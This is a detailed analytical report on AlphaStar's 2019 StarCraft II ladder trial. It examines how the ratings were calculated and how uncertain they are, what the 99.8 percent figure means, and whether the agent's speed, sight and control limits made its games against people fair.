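The games were played on Blizzard's European server, on balance patch 4.9.3. AlphaStar could meet only players who had opted in, which Vinyals and colleagues say most players did. The normal matchmaking system chose the pairings, so nobody could ask for a game against it. Games against AlphaStar changed a player's MMR as usual, so its opponents had the same reasons to try to win as in any other game.

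AlphaStar received no information about its opponent's identity, and the opponent saw only an anonymous account name. Blizzard said DeepMind wanted to test AlphaStar against players using "their usual mix of strategies". David Silver, who co-led the project, gives a similar reason in Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*: the team wanted to know how well this pool of humans would do in a blind experiment. People who knew they were facing a program might have tried tricks they would not use against a person. The ratings therefore describe AlphaStar's strength against unsuspecting opponents, not against someone who had studied it.

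AlphaStar did not learn from these games, so each version's strength stayed the same throughout. This makes its rating easier to estimate than that of a person, who may improve, get tired or have a bad week.

The ladder had seven maps at the time. Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks before the test, and DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar for the new maps. It played only on the four that remained from the previous selection: Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy. This gave AlphaStar little advantage, because human players may also exclude up to three maps. (Since everyone has to accept at least four of the seven, any two players have at least one map in common.)

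DeepMind tested three versions of AlphaStar, each with one agent per race:

| Version | Training | Games per race | Starting point on the ladder | Place among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar Supervised | Imitation only | 30 | New, unranked accounts | Top 16% |
| AlphaStar Mid | 27 days in the league | 60 | New, unranked accounts | Top 0.5% |
| AlphaStar Final | 44 days in the league | 30 | Several accounts, with ratings based on Mid's | Top 0.15% on average |

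That makes 360 games in total, but the 99.8 percent figure depends only on the 90 games of AlphaStar Final.

### How players found the accounts

Players started looking for AlphaStar as soon as they heard about the trial. *Where's AlphaStar?* (Gong, 2019), a news report from 28 July, describes them posting replays of suspicious opponents on Reddit. One post singled out three accounts with "barcode" names, which consist only of capital I's and small l's and are almost impossible to tell apart on screen. The names alone were weak evidence, since many people use them too. But each account had played exactly 60 games, with two winning 53 and the third winning 52.

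The replays of the three accounts also showed no control groups, which are groups of units that human players assign to number keys so that they can select them quickly. A Reddit user took their absence as proof that a program was sending commands directly to the game, though Gong cautioned that nobody knew how reliable this test was.

The suspicion was correct. According to Scientific American, DeepMind used three accounts, and players noticed that all three had played the same number of games over a similar period. Some who watched the replays also saw actions that looked extremely difficult or impossible for a person.

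Vinyals and colleagues write that they stopped the Mid test while its rating was still rising because players had broken AlphaStar's anonymity after 50 games. Since Mid played 60 games per race, its last ten or so presumably came after the discovery, and some of those opponents may have known they were playing AlphaStar.

Stopping early also makes Mid harder to compare with Final. A new account starts unranked and has to climb the ladder, and Mid had not finished climbing. Its place in the top 0.5 percent may therefore understate its strength, and the 17 extra days of training may have helped less than the difference between the two results suggests.

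For AlphaStar Final, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and switched between them regularly, which made the agents harder to spot and let them play several games at once. Each account received a starting rating drawn at random from AlphaStar Mid's estimated ratings, pooled across all three races. The final test therefore began near the top of the ladder and avoided the many games against weak opponents that starting each account from scratch would have required.

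### From game results to a rating

After this change, DeepMind could no longer read AlphaStar's rating off the ladder. Battle.net adjusts a player's MMR a little after every game, so an account needs many games before its starting value stops mattering. Each new account started at a random value and played only some of the games. DeepMind therefore calculated the ratings itself, using the probability model behind MMR, which Blizzard provided. The three Grandmaster-level ratings in the *Nature* paper are DeepMind's estimates, not the MMR of any single ladder account.

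The model gives the probability that a player with rating r beats opponent i, whose rating is r_i:

P(win) = Φ((r − r_i) / (400 √(2 + u² + u_i²)))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve. Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x, so it rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. In this model, each player performs somewhat better or worse than their rating from game to game, and the better performance wins. u and u_i are the uncertainties of the two ratings, on a scale from 0.1 to 1.

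Vinyals and colleagues set both uncertainties to 0.1, the minimum on Battle.net. The bottom of the fraction is then 400 × √2.02, or about 568:

P(win) = Φ((r − r_i) / 568)

Some values show what a difference in rating means:

| Rating advantage | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 200 | 64% |
| 400 | 76% |
| 568 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

Setting the uncertainties to the minimum slightly lowered AlphaStar's ratings. If AlphaStar's own uncertainty were 1, as it might be for a new account, the divisor would be 694. A player who wins 60 percent of games against opponents who all have the same rating would then be rated 176 points above them, compared with 144 points under DeepMind's setting.

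To find r, DeepMind used maximum likelihood. This means choosing the rating under which the actual results would have been most probable:

r̂ = the value of r that maximises ∏ P(result of game i | r, r_i)

The product runs over all of an agent's games. Each win contributes Φ((r − r_i)/568), and each loss contributes 1 minus that value.

In an invented example, an agent beats opponents rated 5,600 and 5,900 and then loses to one rated 6,200. The calculation tries out different ratings for the agent:

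| Possible rating | Win against 5,600 | Win against 5,900 | Loss to 6,200 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,800 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 6,000 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 6,200 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 6,400 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The three results are most probable together at a rating just under 6,200, because a lower rating makes the two wins less likely and a higher one makes the loss less likely. Their combined probability is almost as high at 6,000 and 6,400, so three games give very little information about the agent's strength.

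This method does not use an account's starting rating. The starting rating affects which opponents the agent meets, but the formula takes their strength into account. The method assumes that the games are independent and that every rating was equally plausible before the first game.

### Did the method work?

DeepMind tested its calculation on the last 200 ladder games of TLO, its professional adviser. The formula gave a rating of 6,334, and the average rating that Battle.net had reported for TLO was 6,336.

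The agreement between the two numbers is less impressive than it looks, because this was an easy test. Both come from the same wins and losses. Matchmaking also tries to pair players of similar strength, and a player whose rating is steady will win about half of such games. Almost any reasonable formula would then give a number close to the opponents' average, which is also close to the player's own rating. The test shows that DeepMind had not made a mistake in applying the model. It tells us less about an agent that wins five games out of six, because the exact shape of the curve matters more there. TLO's 200 games are also more than six times as many as each agent played.

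Vinyals and colleagues also plotted how often players won at different rating gaps, both for humans rated above 6,000 and for AlphaStar Final. Both sets of results closely followed the model's predictions. A single rating would describe a program badly if it had an odd pattern of results, such as beating professionals but losing to much weaker players with an unusual style. AlphaStar showed no clear sign of this in its 90 games, though a rare weakness could easily have gone unnoticed in so few.

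### The results for each race

AlphaStar Final won 61 of its 90 games. The Protoss agent did best, with 25 wins out of 30, while the Terran and Zerg agents each won 18. The paper also gives the results against each race:

| Agent | All opponents | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 (rating 6,275) | 11 of 14 (6,196) | 4 of 4 (no rating) | 10 of 12 (6,297) |
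| Terran | 18 of 30 (6,048) | 4 of 8 (5,991) | 4 of 7 (6,209) | 10 of 15 (5,971) |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 (5,835) | 8 of 14 (5,755) | 5 of 10 (5,531) | 5 of 6 (6,500) |

The Terran and Zerg agents each won 18 of 30 games, but their ratings are 213 points apart because the Terran agent met stronger opponents. If all of an agent's opponents had the same rating, 18 wins would put the agent 144 points above them. The Terran agent's opponents must therefore have averaged about 5,900, and the Zerg agent's about 5,690. The Protoss agent faced slightly weaker opponents than the Terran agent did, averaging roughly 5,725, but its 25 wins put it about 550 points above them.

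One entry has no rating because the Protoss agent won all four of its games against Terran players. With no losses, a higher rating always makes the results more probable, so maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate.

The entries based on few games are nearly useless on their own. The highest rating in the table, 6,500 for Zerg against Zerg, comes from six games. With two more losses, the Zerg agent would have won only half of them.

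### How uncertain are the ratings?

The paper gives each agent's rating without a margin of error. This report calculates the margins below from DeepMind's formula and the number of games, using the simplifying assumption that all of an agent's opponents had the same rating.

An agent that wins 18 of 30 games has a win rate of 60 percent. The standard error of this rate, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

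√(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) = 0.089, or 8.9 percentage points

At a win rate of 60 percent, the curve rises by one percentage point for about every 14.7 points of MMR. The standard error of the rating is therefore 8.9 × 14.7, or about 130 MMR.

The standard error of the Protoss agent's win rate is smaller, at 6.8 percentage points. But the curve is flatter at 83 percent, where one percentage point corresponds to about 22.7 MMR, so the standard error of its rating is about 155 MMR. The Protoss agent has the most wins but the least certain rating, because games against opponents it usually beats provide less information about its exact strength.

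The range within about two standard errors on either side should contain the true rating in roughly 95 percent of such tests. Converting these ranges into percentiles is possible because the paper gives a percentile for each of the ratings in its results, so the values in between can be estimated:

| Agent | Rating | Standard error | 95% range | Percentile range | Players ranked above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
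| Protoss | 6,275 | 155 | 5,970–6,580 | 99.82 to over 99.96 | fewer than 40 to about 160 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 130 | 5,790–6,300 | 99.73 to 99.94 | about 50 to 240 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 130 | 5,580–6,090 | 99.55 to 99.87 | about 120 to 400 |

These ranges are small when expressed as percentiles. Even at the bottom of its range, the Zerg agent would be above 99.5 percent of ranked players. Any plausible amount of luck in 30 games would not change the conclusion that all three agents were far better than almost everyone on the ladder.

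Near the top, however, small differences in percentile correspond to large differences in strength, because very few players are spread across a wide range of ratings. A player rated 5,580 would win only about 18 percent of games against one rated 6,090, although both players' percentiles are within half a percentage point of 100.

Grandmaster level, which is limited to the top 200 players, is a stricter test. By the paper's percentiles, it required a rating of about 5,875. The Protoss agent was almost certainly above that rating, and the Terran agent had roughly a 90 percent chance of being above it. The Zerg agent's estimated rating of 5,835 was slightly below it. At the Zerg agent's percentile of 99.76, about 216 players would have ranked ahead of it.

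DeepMind's claim about the Zerg agent could still be right. Grandmasters also have to play regularly, so lower-rated players take the places of some higher-rated players who don't. *MMR Distribution*, an exercise in analysing ladder data, notes that Europe's Grandmaster division can even have fewer than 200 members, depending on how active players are. The rating needed in practice is therefore probably somewhat lower than 5,875. If it was 5,775, for example, the Zerg agent's chance of really being good enough was about two in three, compared with about 40 percent at 5,875. If the threshold was low enough, Vinyals and colleagues were right that the agent's estimated rating was in the Grandmaster range, but 30 games were too few to establish whether its true strength was.

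The three agents' average rating is about 6,053, with a standard error of about 80, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 5,895 to 6,210. That entire range is above the estimated threshold, so AlphaStar as a whole was very probably at Grandmaster level, even if the evidence for its weakest agent is limited.

These margins cover only random variation in the results. They don't cover errors from the model or from opponents whose ratings were out of date, or the possibility that players who opted in did better or worse against AlphaStar than others with the same rating would have.

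Players criticised the small sample as soon as the paper appeared. In *AlphaStar paper is out*, a thread on Blizzard's forum, one of them argued that AlphaStar's ratings were preliminary and much less certain than its opponents' ratings. The calculation above supports this criticism. The same post lists ratings for AlphaStar Mid of 6,066 for Protoss, 5,621 for Terran and 5,920 for Zerg. If these are correct, the Zerg agent's rating fell 85 points from Mid to Final despite 17 more days of training. With a standard error of 130, a drop of this size would not be surprising, and it need not mean that the agent had become worse. The post is not fully reliable, since it gives 25 Final games per race instead of 30.

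Another player in the thread demanded at least a few thousand games, mainly so that opponents would have time to recognise AlphaStar's habits and adapt to them. More games under the same blind conditions, spread across many accounts, would have done little to test whether opponents could adapt. Measuring the rating alone would have required fewer games. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so about 200 games per race would have reduced it to 50 MMR for the Terran and Zerg agents.

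### Above 99.8 percent of whom?

DeepMind compared the agents with the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The three agents' percentiles average 99.85, so the paper's "above 99.8%" and "top 0.15%" both describe the same result. The top 0.15 percent is about 135 players, and the top 0.2 percent is about 180.

The comparison leaves out people who never play on the ladder, former ladder players who had recently been inactive, and players in every other region, most importantly South Korea. Gong explains that South Korean players have long dominated the game, and that some competitions separate them from everyone else because the gap is so large. The gap had been closing, though, and the Finnish player Serral became world champion in 2018. Including the other regions would have added more strong players above AlphaStar and many weak ones below it. Its percentile could have risen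 or fallen, but the number of people ranked above it could only have grown.

People who had opted out of the trial could not meet AlphaStar, but they still had ratings, so DeepMind could rank the agents against them without any games. The same goes for weaker players: AlphaStar Final played high-ranking opponents, and DeepMind inferred from the ratings that it was better than the tens of thousands of people in the lower divisions. AlphaStar Mid's results support this inference, because it had already beaten most of the players it met on its way up.

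It is less clear what counts as one player. A contributor to *Is EU completely DEAD?*, another thread on Blizzard's forum, points out that a popular website for ladder statistics counted entries instead of people. One person could have up to 12 entries in one-on-one play, one for each combination of three regions and four race options (the fourth is a random race). On the European ladder alone, one person could have up to four. Some people also have more than one account. The paper refers to 90,000 "players" but doesn't explain how such duplicates were handled. If it counted entries, there were fewer than 90,000 people, but the percentile would change much only if duplicates were far more common at the top of the ladder than elsewhere.

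### Why 99.8 percent is not a win rate

AlphaStar Final ranked above 99.8 percent of players but won only 68 percent of its games because matchmaking gave it strong opponents. Even the best players would win only half of their games against equally good opponents.

A win rate can be misleading because it depends on the strength of the opponents. The three AlphaStar Mid accounts that players discovered in July had won 158 of their 180 games, or 88 percent, compared with 68 percent for AlphaStar Final, yet Mid had the lower rank. Mid started with unranked accounts and beat many weak players on the way up, whereas Final started near the top.

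Against randomly chosen ranked players, AlphaStar Final would have won nearly every game. Even a player rated 3,500 MMR, at the edge of the top 22 percent, would be about 2,550 points below the average Final agent, and the formula gives that player less than one chance in 100,000 of winning. The exact probability is unreliable across such a large rating gap, since one disconnection or forgotten building would matter more than skill. Still, a win rate over the whole ladder would have been close to 100 percent, making it a poor measure of how AlphaStar compared with the best few hundred players.

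The figure most often compared with AlphaStar's 99.8 percent is the 99.4 percent of games won by OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI's report on the program, that it played 7,257 online games against 3,193 teams from the public between 18 and 21 April 2019 and won 7,215 of them. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that OpenAI Five had defeated "99.4% of online players", which makes the win rate sound like a place in a ranking.

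OpenAI's report adds to the confusion by stating elsewhere that the program defeated 99.4 percent of human players. Counting teams instead of games gives a slightly different result, since 29 teams won at least once and the other 99.1 percent never did.

The wins also include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some of them before play properly began. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because people often gave up when they were losing, though they acknowledge that a few teams probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent. Including them makes little difference to the win rate, but people played only a little more than half of the counted games to the end.

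The two trials also had nearly opposite designs. OpenAI's opponents knew they were playing a program, could try again, and could be of any skill level, because OpenAI wanted to find out whether creative or unusual play could beat its program consistently. DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity and let matchmaking find opponents near its level, because it wanted a rating on the same scale as human players' ratings. OpenAI's 99.4 percent win rate and AlphaStar's rank above 99.8 percent of players on a ladder therefore measure different things, and the small difference between the figures is not evidence that AlphaStar was the stronger program.

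## Did the agent play under human limits of speed, sight and control?

After complaints about the 2018 matches, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a stricter speed limit and made it play through a camera view in its ladder games. Vinyals and colleagues say there is no generally accepted standard of fairness for real-time matches between people and computers, so they set the conditions with professional players and Blizzard staff. They wanted limits because Blizzard designed StarCraft II around what people can physically do, and a player without those limits would in effect be playing a different game.

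### The speed limit

On the ladder, AlphaStar could carry out at most 22 agent actions in any five seconds. An agent action is a complete order, which specifies the units, the command and the target. DeepMind notes that the game's own counter can score each one as up to three actions. The highest speed the counter could show should therefore be:

22 actions × 12 five-second periods × 3 = 792 APM

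Moving the camera also used up one of the 22 actions, although the game's counter ignores camera movements.

This was stricter than the limit in the December matches, as Irpan reported it. In agent actions, the two limits compare as follows:

| Period | December 2018 | Ladder, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50 | 22 |
| 15 seconds | 100 | 66 |
| 1 minute | 300 | 264 |

DeepMind cut the agent's maximum action rate by more than half for short bursts, but by only 12 percent over a whole minute. This fits the complaints, which were about bursts in battle.

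A ceiling of 792 APM is still high. In their 2017 experiments, Vinyals and colleagues let their programs act once every eight game steps, or about 180 APM, a rate they considered reasonable for intermediate players. Those programs also had to select units and command them in separate actions, as people do.

The published rule also doesn't require AlphaStar to spread its 22 actions over the five seconds. At one action per game step, it could use them all within a second and then do nothing for four. Blizzard had announced caps on effective actions per second as well as per minute, but the paper and DeepMind's blog post describe only the five-second limit.

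### How fast was AlphaStar in practice?

Vinyals and colleagues published two measures of speed from the ladder games, both counted by StarCraft II. APM (actions per minute) includes every action, while EPM (effective actions per minute) is meant to leave out redundant ones. The 99.9th percentile is the speed a player exceeded only one thousandth of the time.

| Race and player | Average APM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum | Average EPM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
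|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran: AlphaStar | 200 | 554 | 755 | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran: humans | 260 | 789 | 890 | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss: AlphaStar | 205 | 537 | 621 | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss: humans | 234 | 907 | 1,814 | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg: AlphaStar | 259 | 823 | 1,192 | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg: humans | 317 | 1,663 | 4,199 | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute (APM) than the humans with every race, but 3 to 13 percent more effective actions per minute (EPM). Between 81 and 92 percent of its actions were effective, compared with 65 to 71 percent of the humans' actions. Players who complained online that its effective speed was far beyond human speed were therefore wrong about the averages.

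DeepMind's main defence is that AlphaStar's peaks were substantially lower than those of humans. This is true of every peak in the table, but the human peaks are a poor guide to how fast people can do useful things. Nobody gives 70 considered orders a second, so the fastest human Protoss and Zerg bursts almost certainly came from holding down a key. EPM does not reliably remove this kind of repetition. The game's filter removed no actions from the Protoss burst, which was 1,814 by both measures, and less than one percent from the Zerg burst.

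A better comparison would cover only battles, where Korzekwa doubted that any professional had usefully exceeded 400 to 450 APM. AlphaStar's 99.9th percentiles for Protoss and Terran are above that range. But if these percentiles refer to playing time, AlphaStar exceeded them for only about 0.6 seconds in total in a ten-minute game. The December agents had sometimes stayed above 500 APM for more than five seconds at a time, so the new agents' peak speed was clearly lower.

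AlphaStar's usual speed in battle was somewhere between its overall average and its rare peaks, but the published figures can't narrow that range because they don't separate battles from quiet periods. Before the *Nature* paper appeared, AI Impacts had warned that comparing AlphaStar's control with a person's is harder than it looks, and the paper's figures don't solve this problem.

### Why did the Zerg agent exceed 792?

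The Zerg agent reached 1,192 APM, although the simple calculation gives a ceiling of 792. The limit probably covered only non-duplicate actions. Mathieu and colleagues explain that the agent can repeat some orders up to four times in one game step, mainly to build many Zerg units quickly. People can do the same by pressing a key very fast.

An order to build a unit needs a selection and a command but no target. If the agent repeats the command four times, the game's counter might score five actions, while the speed limit counts one. With 22 such orders in five seconds, the ceiling would be:

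22 × 12 × 5 = 1,320 APM

The observed maximum fits below this. The Terran and Protoss agents, which had less use for repeated orders, stayed below 792.

Repeated orders are the better explanation for such a number, though Vinyals and colleagues do not give one. If DeepMind calculated speeds over periods shorter than five seconds, a brief burst could also exceed 792 without any repeated orders, but the Terran and Protoss agents would then probably have exceeded it at some point too.

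If this is right, the high Zerg maximum is not a sign of superhuman fighting. Turning many larvae into soldiers at once is useful, but a human player has to do little more than hold down a key.

### What happened under other speed limits?

DeepMind also trained agents under looser and stricter limits, in the simplified two-day setup it used for its other experiments. Vinyals and colleagues rated each agent against the same set of test agents:

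| Limit, compared with AlphaStar's | Agent actions per five seconds | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | – | 1,392 |

Halving the limit lowered the agent's rating by four points, a negligible amount, while doubling it lowered the rating by 129 points, enough for the agent with the normal limit to win roughly 60 percent of games between the two.

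The higher limits made the agent worse, which Vinyals and colleagues had not expected, since an agent that can act faster could always act more slowly. They suggest that the faster agents may have spent more of their training on refining their control of units and less on learning different strategies. This fits with how reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on whatever is easiest to improve. With much longer training, the faster agents might have caught up.

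The results at the lower end show that reinforcement learning had taught the agent much more than how to click fast. At 10 percent of the limit, it could give only about 26 orders a minute, but it still scored 1,145, compared with 936 for the imitation network and 603 for the built-in Elite bot.

But the experiment doesn't rule out that speed gave AlphaStar an advantage over people, because all the test opponents were agents that could control units as precisely as it could. A fast opponent may be much harder for a person, who has to aim with a mouse.

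DeepMind also had AlphaStar Supervised, the version trained only by imitation, play against copies of itself with different speed limits. The normal limit of 22 actions in five seconds prevented extreme bursts but did not weaken the agent, so an agent that plays at roughly the pace of a good amateur almost never needs more than that.

### Reaction time

AlphaStar's reactions had two separate delays. The first was the time needed to send data over the network, process the observation and calculate the order. On average, about 110 milliseconds passed between the game producing an observation and carrying out the agent's order. This delay occurred only in real-time games against people, not in training, so AlphaStar played on the ladder under slightly different conditions from those it had learned under.

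The second delay was the wait before the next observation. AlphaStar chose the length of this wait as part of each order. It averaged 370 milliseconds but was sometimes several seconds. The paper's diagram labels the delay as about 200 milliseconds, which may be a typical value, since a few long waits pull up the average. AlphaStar received no new information while it waited, so it could not react to an ambush that began just after an observation until the next one.

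Adding the two figures would give 480 milliseconds, but that isn't AlphaStar's average reaction time. An event can happen at any point during the wait. If every wait lasted exactly 370 milliseconds, the average time from an event to the response would be:

370 / 2 + 110 = 295 milliseconds

In practice, AlphaStar's waits vary in length, and an event is more likely to fall in a long wait than a short one, which raises the average reaction time. In a battle, however, AlphaStar could choose much shorter waits. With waits of two game steps, or about 90 milliseconds, the average would fall to 155 milliseconds.

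The 370 milliseconds therefore reflect how AlphaStar behaved, but the rules allowed it to observe far more often. Mathieu and colleagues write that acting at every game step would be unfair to people, who can't give orders that fast.

AlphaStar made a decision every 370 milliseconds on average, which is about 162 a minute, or 13 to 14 every five seconds. That average was about 60 percent of its allowance, so it could have played much faster in fights.

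A program can also have a human-like reaction time without playing like a human. Canaan and colleagues describe the same problem with OpenAI's Dota 2 program, which had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's, but interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for humans. A person has to notice an event, understand it, decide what to do and move a hand. A program with the same total delay uses that time very differently because it never has to search the screen for what changed.

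### Sight

AlphaStar received a list of units instead of finding them in a picture. The list gave few details about enemies outside the camera view, which covered a rectangle of 32 by 20 units of game distance. A human player gets similar information about those enemies from the dots on the small overview map.

DeepMind also changed the information AlphaStar received about cloaked units, after complaints in January. An enemy cloaked unit now appeared in AlphaStar's list of units only when it was inside the camera view, and most of its properties stayed hidden unless AlphaStar had a way to detect it. Because the unit was still listed whenever it was in view, AlphaStar couldn't overlook it the way a person can.

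Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the list also included information that people have to infer or remember. They give three examples:

- **Armour upgrades.** AlphaStar received the upgrades of any enemy unit it could see.
- **Attack cooldowns.** It received the time until a unit could shoot again. A player who knows this can move a unit between shots without losing any damage, which people learn to do by rhythm.
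- **Hidden units.** When units stood on top of one another, AlphaStar received a separate entry for each. On a screen, a dense group of small units is hard to count.

The camera also restricted information about the opponent's units but not about AlphaStar's own. The agent could therefore fight on one side of the map while still receiving the health of each of its own units on the other side. A person would have to move the camera or select those units to check their health.

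Mathieu and colleagues later wrote that the interface was as fair as possible and that its information did not differ significantly from what people receive. This is reasonable if it means a very attentive person could in principle work out nearly all of that information. But much of the difficulty of StarCraft II comes from having too little attention for everything on the screen, and AlphaStar received all of the information every time.

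People also have some advantages. They can watch the screen continuously, while AlphaStar received separate snapshots. They hear sounds when something happens elsewhere, though AlphaStar's map gave it much the same information by marking places under attack. AlphaStar's list of units and effects could hold only 512 entries, and in the rare games with more, the rest were missing.

### How much did the camera cost?

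DeepMind tested the effect of the camera on networks trained only by imitation. The networks won 96 percent of their games against the Elite bot without the camera and 87 percent with it, so the camera roughly tripled the share of games they failed to win, from 4 to 13 percent.

This is good evidence that the camera restricted the agent. The agent had to use some of its orders to look around, and it could not see details of enemies outside the camera's view. But a network that only imitates people has had no chance to learn how to use the camera to win. In January, DeepMind had compared two agents after a week of reinforcement learning, one with a camera and one without, and their ratings were almost equal. The camera therefore probably weakened AlphaStar Final less than the nine points suggest, but DeepMind did not measure the effect.

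### Control

AlphaStar's greatest remaining advantage was probably precision. To save a damaged Stalker, a person has to click on it in a moving crowd, press the key for Blink and click on a safe place. AlphaStar gave the same order by specifying the unit, the ability and a point on the map. The game might count three actions for both, even though AlphaStar had no risk of clicking on the wrong Stalker.

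AlphaStar could still pick a bad target, because its choices were partly random. But unlike a person's errors, these did not become more frequent when it acted faster.

AlphaStar could also select any of its own units, wherever they were. A person can select a prepared control group from anywhere, but can't instantly pick a new combination from three different places. The difference matters most in attacks from several sides, like the one with Stalkers in the fourth game against MaNa.

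The rules for targets were more balanced. For some orders, such as constructing a building, AlphaStar could choose only places inside the camera view. It could also target units only inside the view, but it could send its units to any point on the map. (The rule that Blizzard had announced before the trial, which limited movement to places in view, would have been stricter than the one for people, who can click anywhere on the overview map.)

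AlphaStar chose points from a 256 by 256 grid covering the whole map. This was less precise than a person's mouse click inside the camera view, but more precise outside it, where a person has to click on the small overview map.

Vinyals and colleagues describe these advantages but write that the agent "does not seem to exploit these extra capabilities", because it learned from human games. This is plausible, since the people in those games selected units with a mouse and number keys, and a penalty kept AlphaStar close to human play throughout training. But AlphaStar developed its own strategies despite the penalty, so it may also have developed new ways of selecting units.

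For evidence, the paper refers to a statement it includes from TLO, who describes AlphaStar's control in general and does not mention selecting distant units. DeepMind could have counted how often AlphaStar gave one order to units too far apart to fit on one screen, but the paper includes no such figure.

### Who approved the conditions?

Vinyals and colleagues write that a professional player, TLO, approved AlphaStar's play under these conditions. In his statement at the end of the paper's methods section, TLO says he found AlphaStar very different from the January version. Its control was "excellent and precise" but not superhuman, at least not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. He thought it was better than people in some ways and worse in others, and that overall it felt "very fair". He noticed that AlphaStar no longer always caught everything when he attacked in several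 places at once, and he attributed this to the camera.

TLO was well placed to judge because he had lost to the December version, knew the new rules in detail, and had played StarCraft II at a level few people reach. His observation about multi-tasking is specific enough to be useful, and it matches how the camera should work.

But TLO was a member of the AlphaStar team and a co-author of the paper. He had helped design the limits, so he was partly judging his own work. The paper discloses his role but includes no assessment by a professional player from outside the team. His opinion may still be right, but it is much weaker evidence than approval by several independent players would have been.

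His standard is also lenient, because a person could theoretically carry out almost any single order that AlphaStar gave. A stricter test is whether anyone could carry out all of them in the same few seconds without mistakes.

DeepMind's blog post quotes two other professionals, who had both advised the project. MaNa wrote that the limits on actions and the camera now made for compelling games. Kelazhur credited AlphaStar with "the reflexes and speed of the best pros". Neither wrote that the conditions were fair. Kelazhur's comparison suggests that AlphaStar seemed faster than most players with a similar rating, though its average speed was about the same as its opponents'.

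### Can a match between a person and a program be fair?

Canaan and colleagues argue that complete fairness is impossible. Input and output, the two kinds of fairness in most complaints about AlphaStar, are only part of their list. They add several others, and AlphaStar differed from its opponents in all of them:

- **Experience.** Each main agent learned from roughly 95 billion different decisions. If these were 370 milliseconds apart, as on the ladder, they add up to about 1,100 years of play. Someone who had played eight hours a day since the game's release in 2010 would have had about three.
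- **Knowledge.** AlphaStar started with what it had learned from almost a million human games. People can watch replays too, but not nearly as many.
- **Computing power.** Each agent played on a single consumer graphics card, but its training took 44 days on specialised hardware. Comparing either with a brain is difficult, since nobody can easily separate the energy a person uses for playing from the energy used for everything else.
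- **Psychology.** AlphaStar could not get tired, nervous or angry.
- **Common sense.** People arrive with knowledge of the world and can apply it in situations they have never met in the game. AlphaStar had only what it learned from StarCraft II.

When people play each other, most of these differences count as skill. People don't usually call a match unfair just because one player has practised more or stays calmer. Canaan and colleagues point out that people often judge the same advantages differently when a machine has them.

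They also discuss a test that Peter Stone and colleagues proposed for football between humans and robots, which is whether the conditions preserve the essence of the game. If the robots win, people should agree that they won at football. The test suits StarCraft II well because some units are balanced on the assumption that nobody can control each of them separately, and a player who can changes which strategies work. The December agents failed this test at least once, when they beat Immortals with Stalkers. The ladder agents came much closer to passing it because they could no longer give so many different orders in a single fight.

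Some critics wanted DeepMind to go further and make AlphaStar play from the picture on the screen, with a simulated mouse. This would have removed most of the objections about sight and control. Canaan and colleagues warn that such demands have no clear stopping point. A program that plays from pixels still measures distances better than a person, so critics could next ask for a robot arm on a real keyboard. Researchers would then be working on vision and robotics instead of the decisions that make the game interesting. This argument applies to perfect imitation of a human player, but it doesn't rule out a modest step such as adding some random error to AlphaStar's clicks.

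Professionals tap keys much faster in quiet moments than in battles, so in a fight they are probably limited by how quickly they can decide what to do, not by their hands. On this view, AlphaStar's fast and accurate fighting was a form of skill, and an agent with human-like hands would have played in much the same way. The argument is stronger for speed than for precision. A player may think of saving one Stalker but not try because a missed click could lose the battle, a risk that AlphaStar did not have to consider.

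### Which differences mattered most?

DeepMind released the replays of all the ladder games, and these could settle some of the remaining questions. Others would need new games against people with a modified agent:

| Difference | Whom it favoured | How to find out how much it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in battles | Unclear | Measure it in the replays, as Korzekwa did for the December games |
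| Selecting units anywhere | AlphaStar | Count such orders in the replays |
| Exact clicks | AlphaStar | New games with random errors added |
| Complete list of visible units | AlphaStar | New games with some entries missing |
| Camera movements using up the action limit | Humans | New games with free camera movements |
| Technical delay absent from training | Humans | New games after training with the delay |
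| Waiting between observations | Mostly humans | Compare events and responses in the replays |

A replay records a player's orders but not what the player noticed. A player who doesn't respond to a cloaked unit may have overlooked it or been too busy elsewhere. The replays therefore can't show how many of AlphaStar's wins depended on information that its opponents had on their screens but missed.

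AlphaStar's advantages in precision and attention probably outweighed its handicaps. It had those advantages in every fight, while the technical delay was short and the agent could reduce its waiting time when it needed to. But no experiment has measured the combined effect on its rating.

Any advantages AlphaStar had in speed, sight or control would have to be very large to change its percentile much. If they added 500 MMR, its average rating without them would be about 5,550 instead of 6,050, which is still above roughly 99.5 percent of ranked players. The Grandmaster claim is more sensitive, because removing an advantage of only about 180 points would bring the average down to the estimated Grandmaster threshold of 5,875.

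## Was it as good as the best professionals, and would it have held up against prepared opponents?

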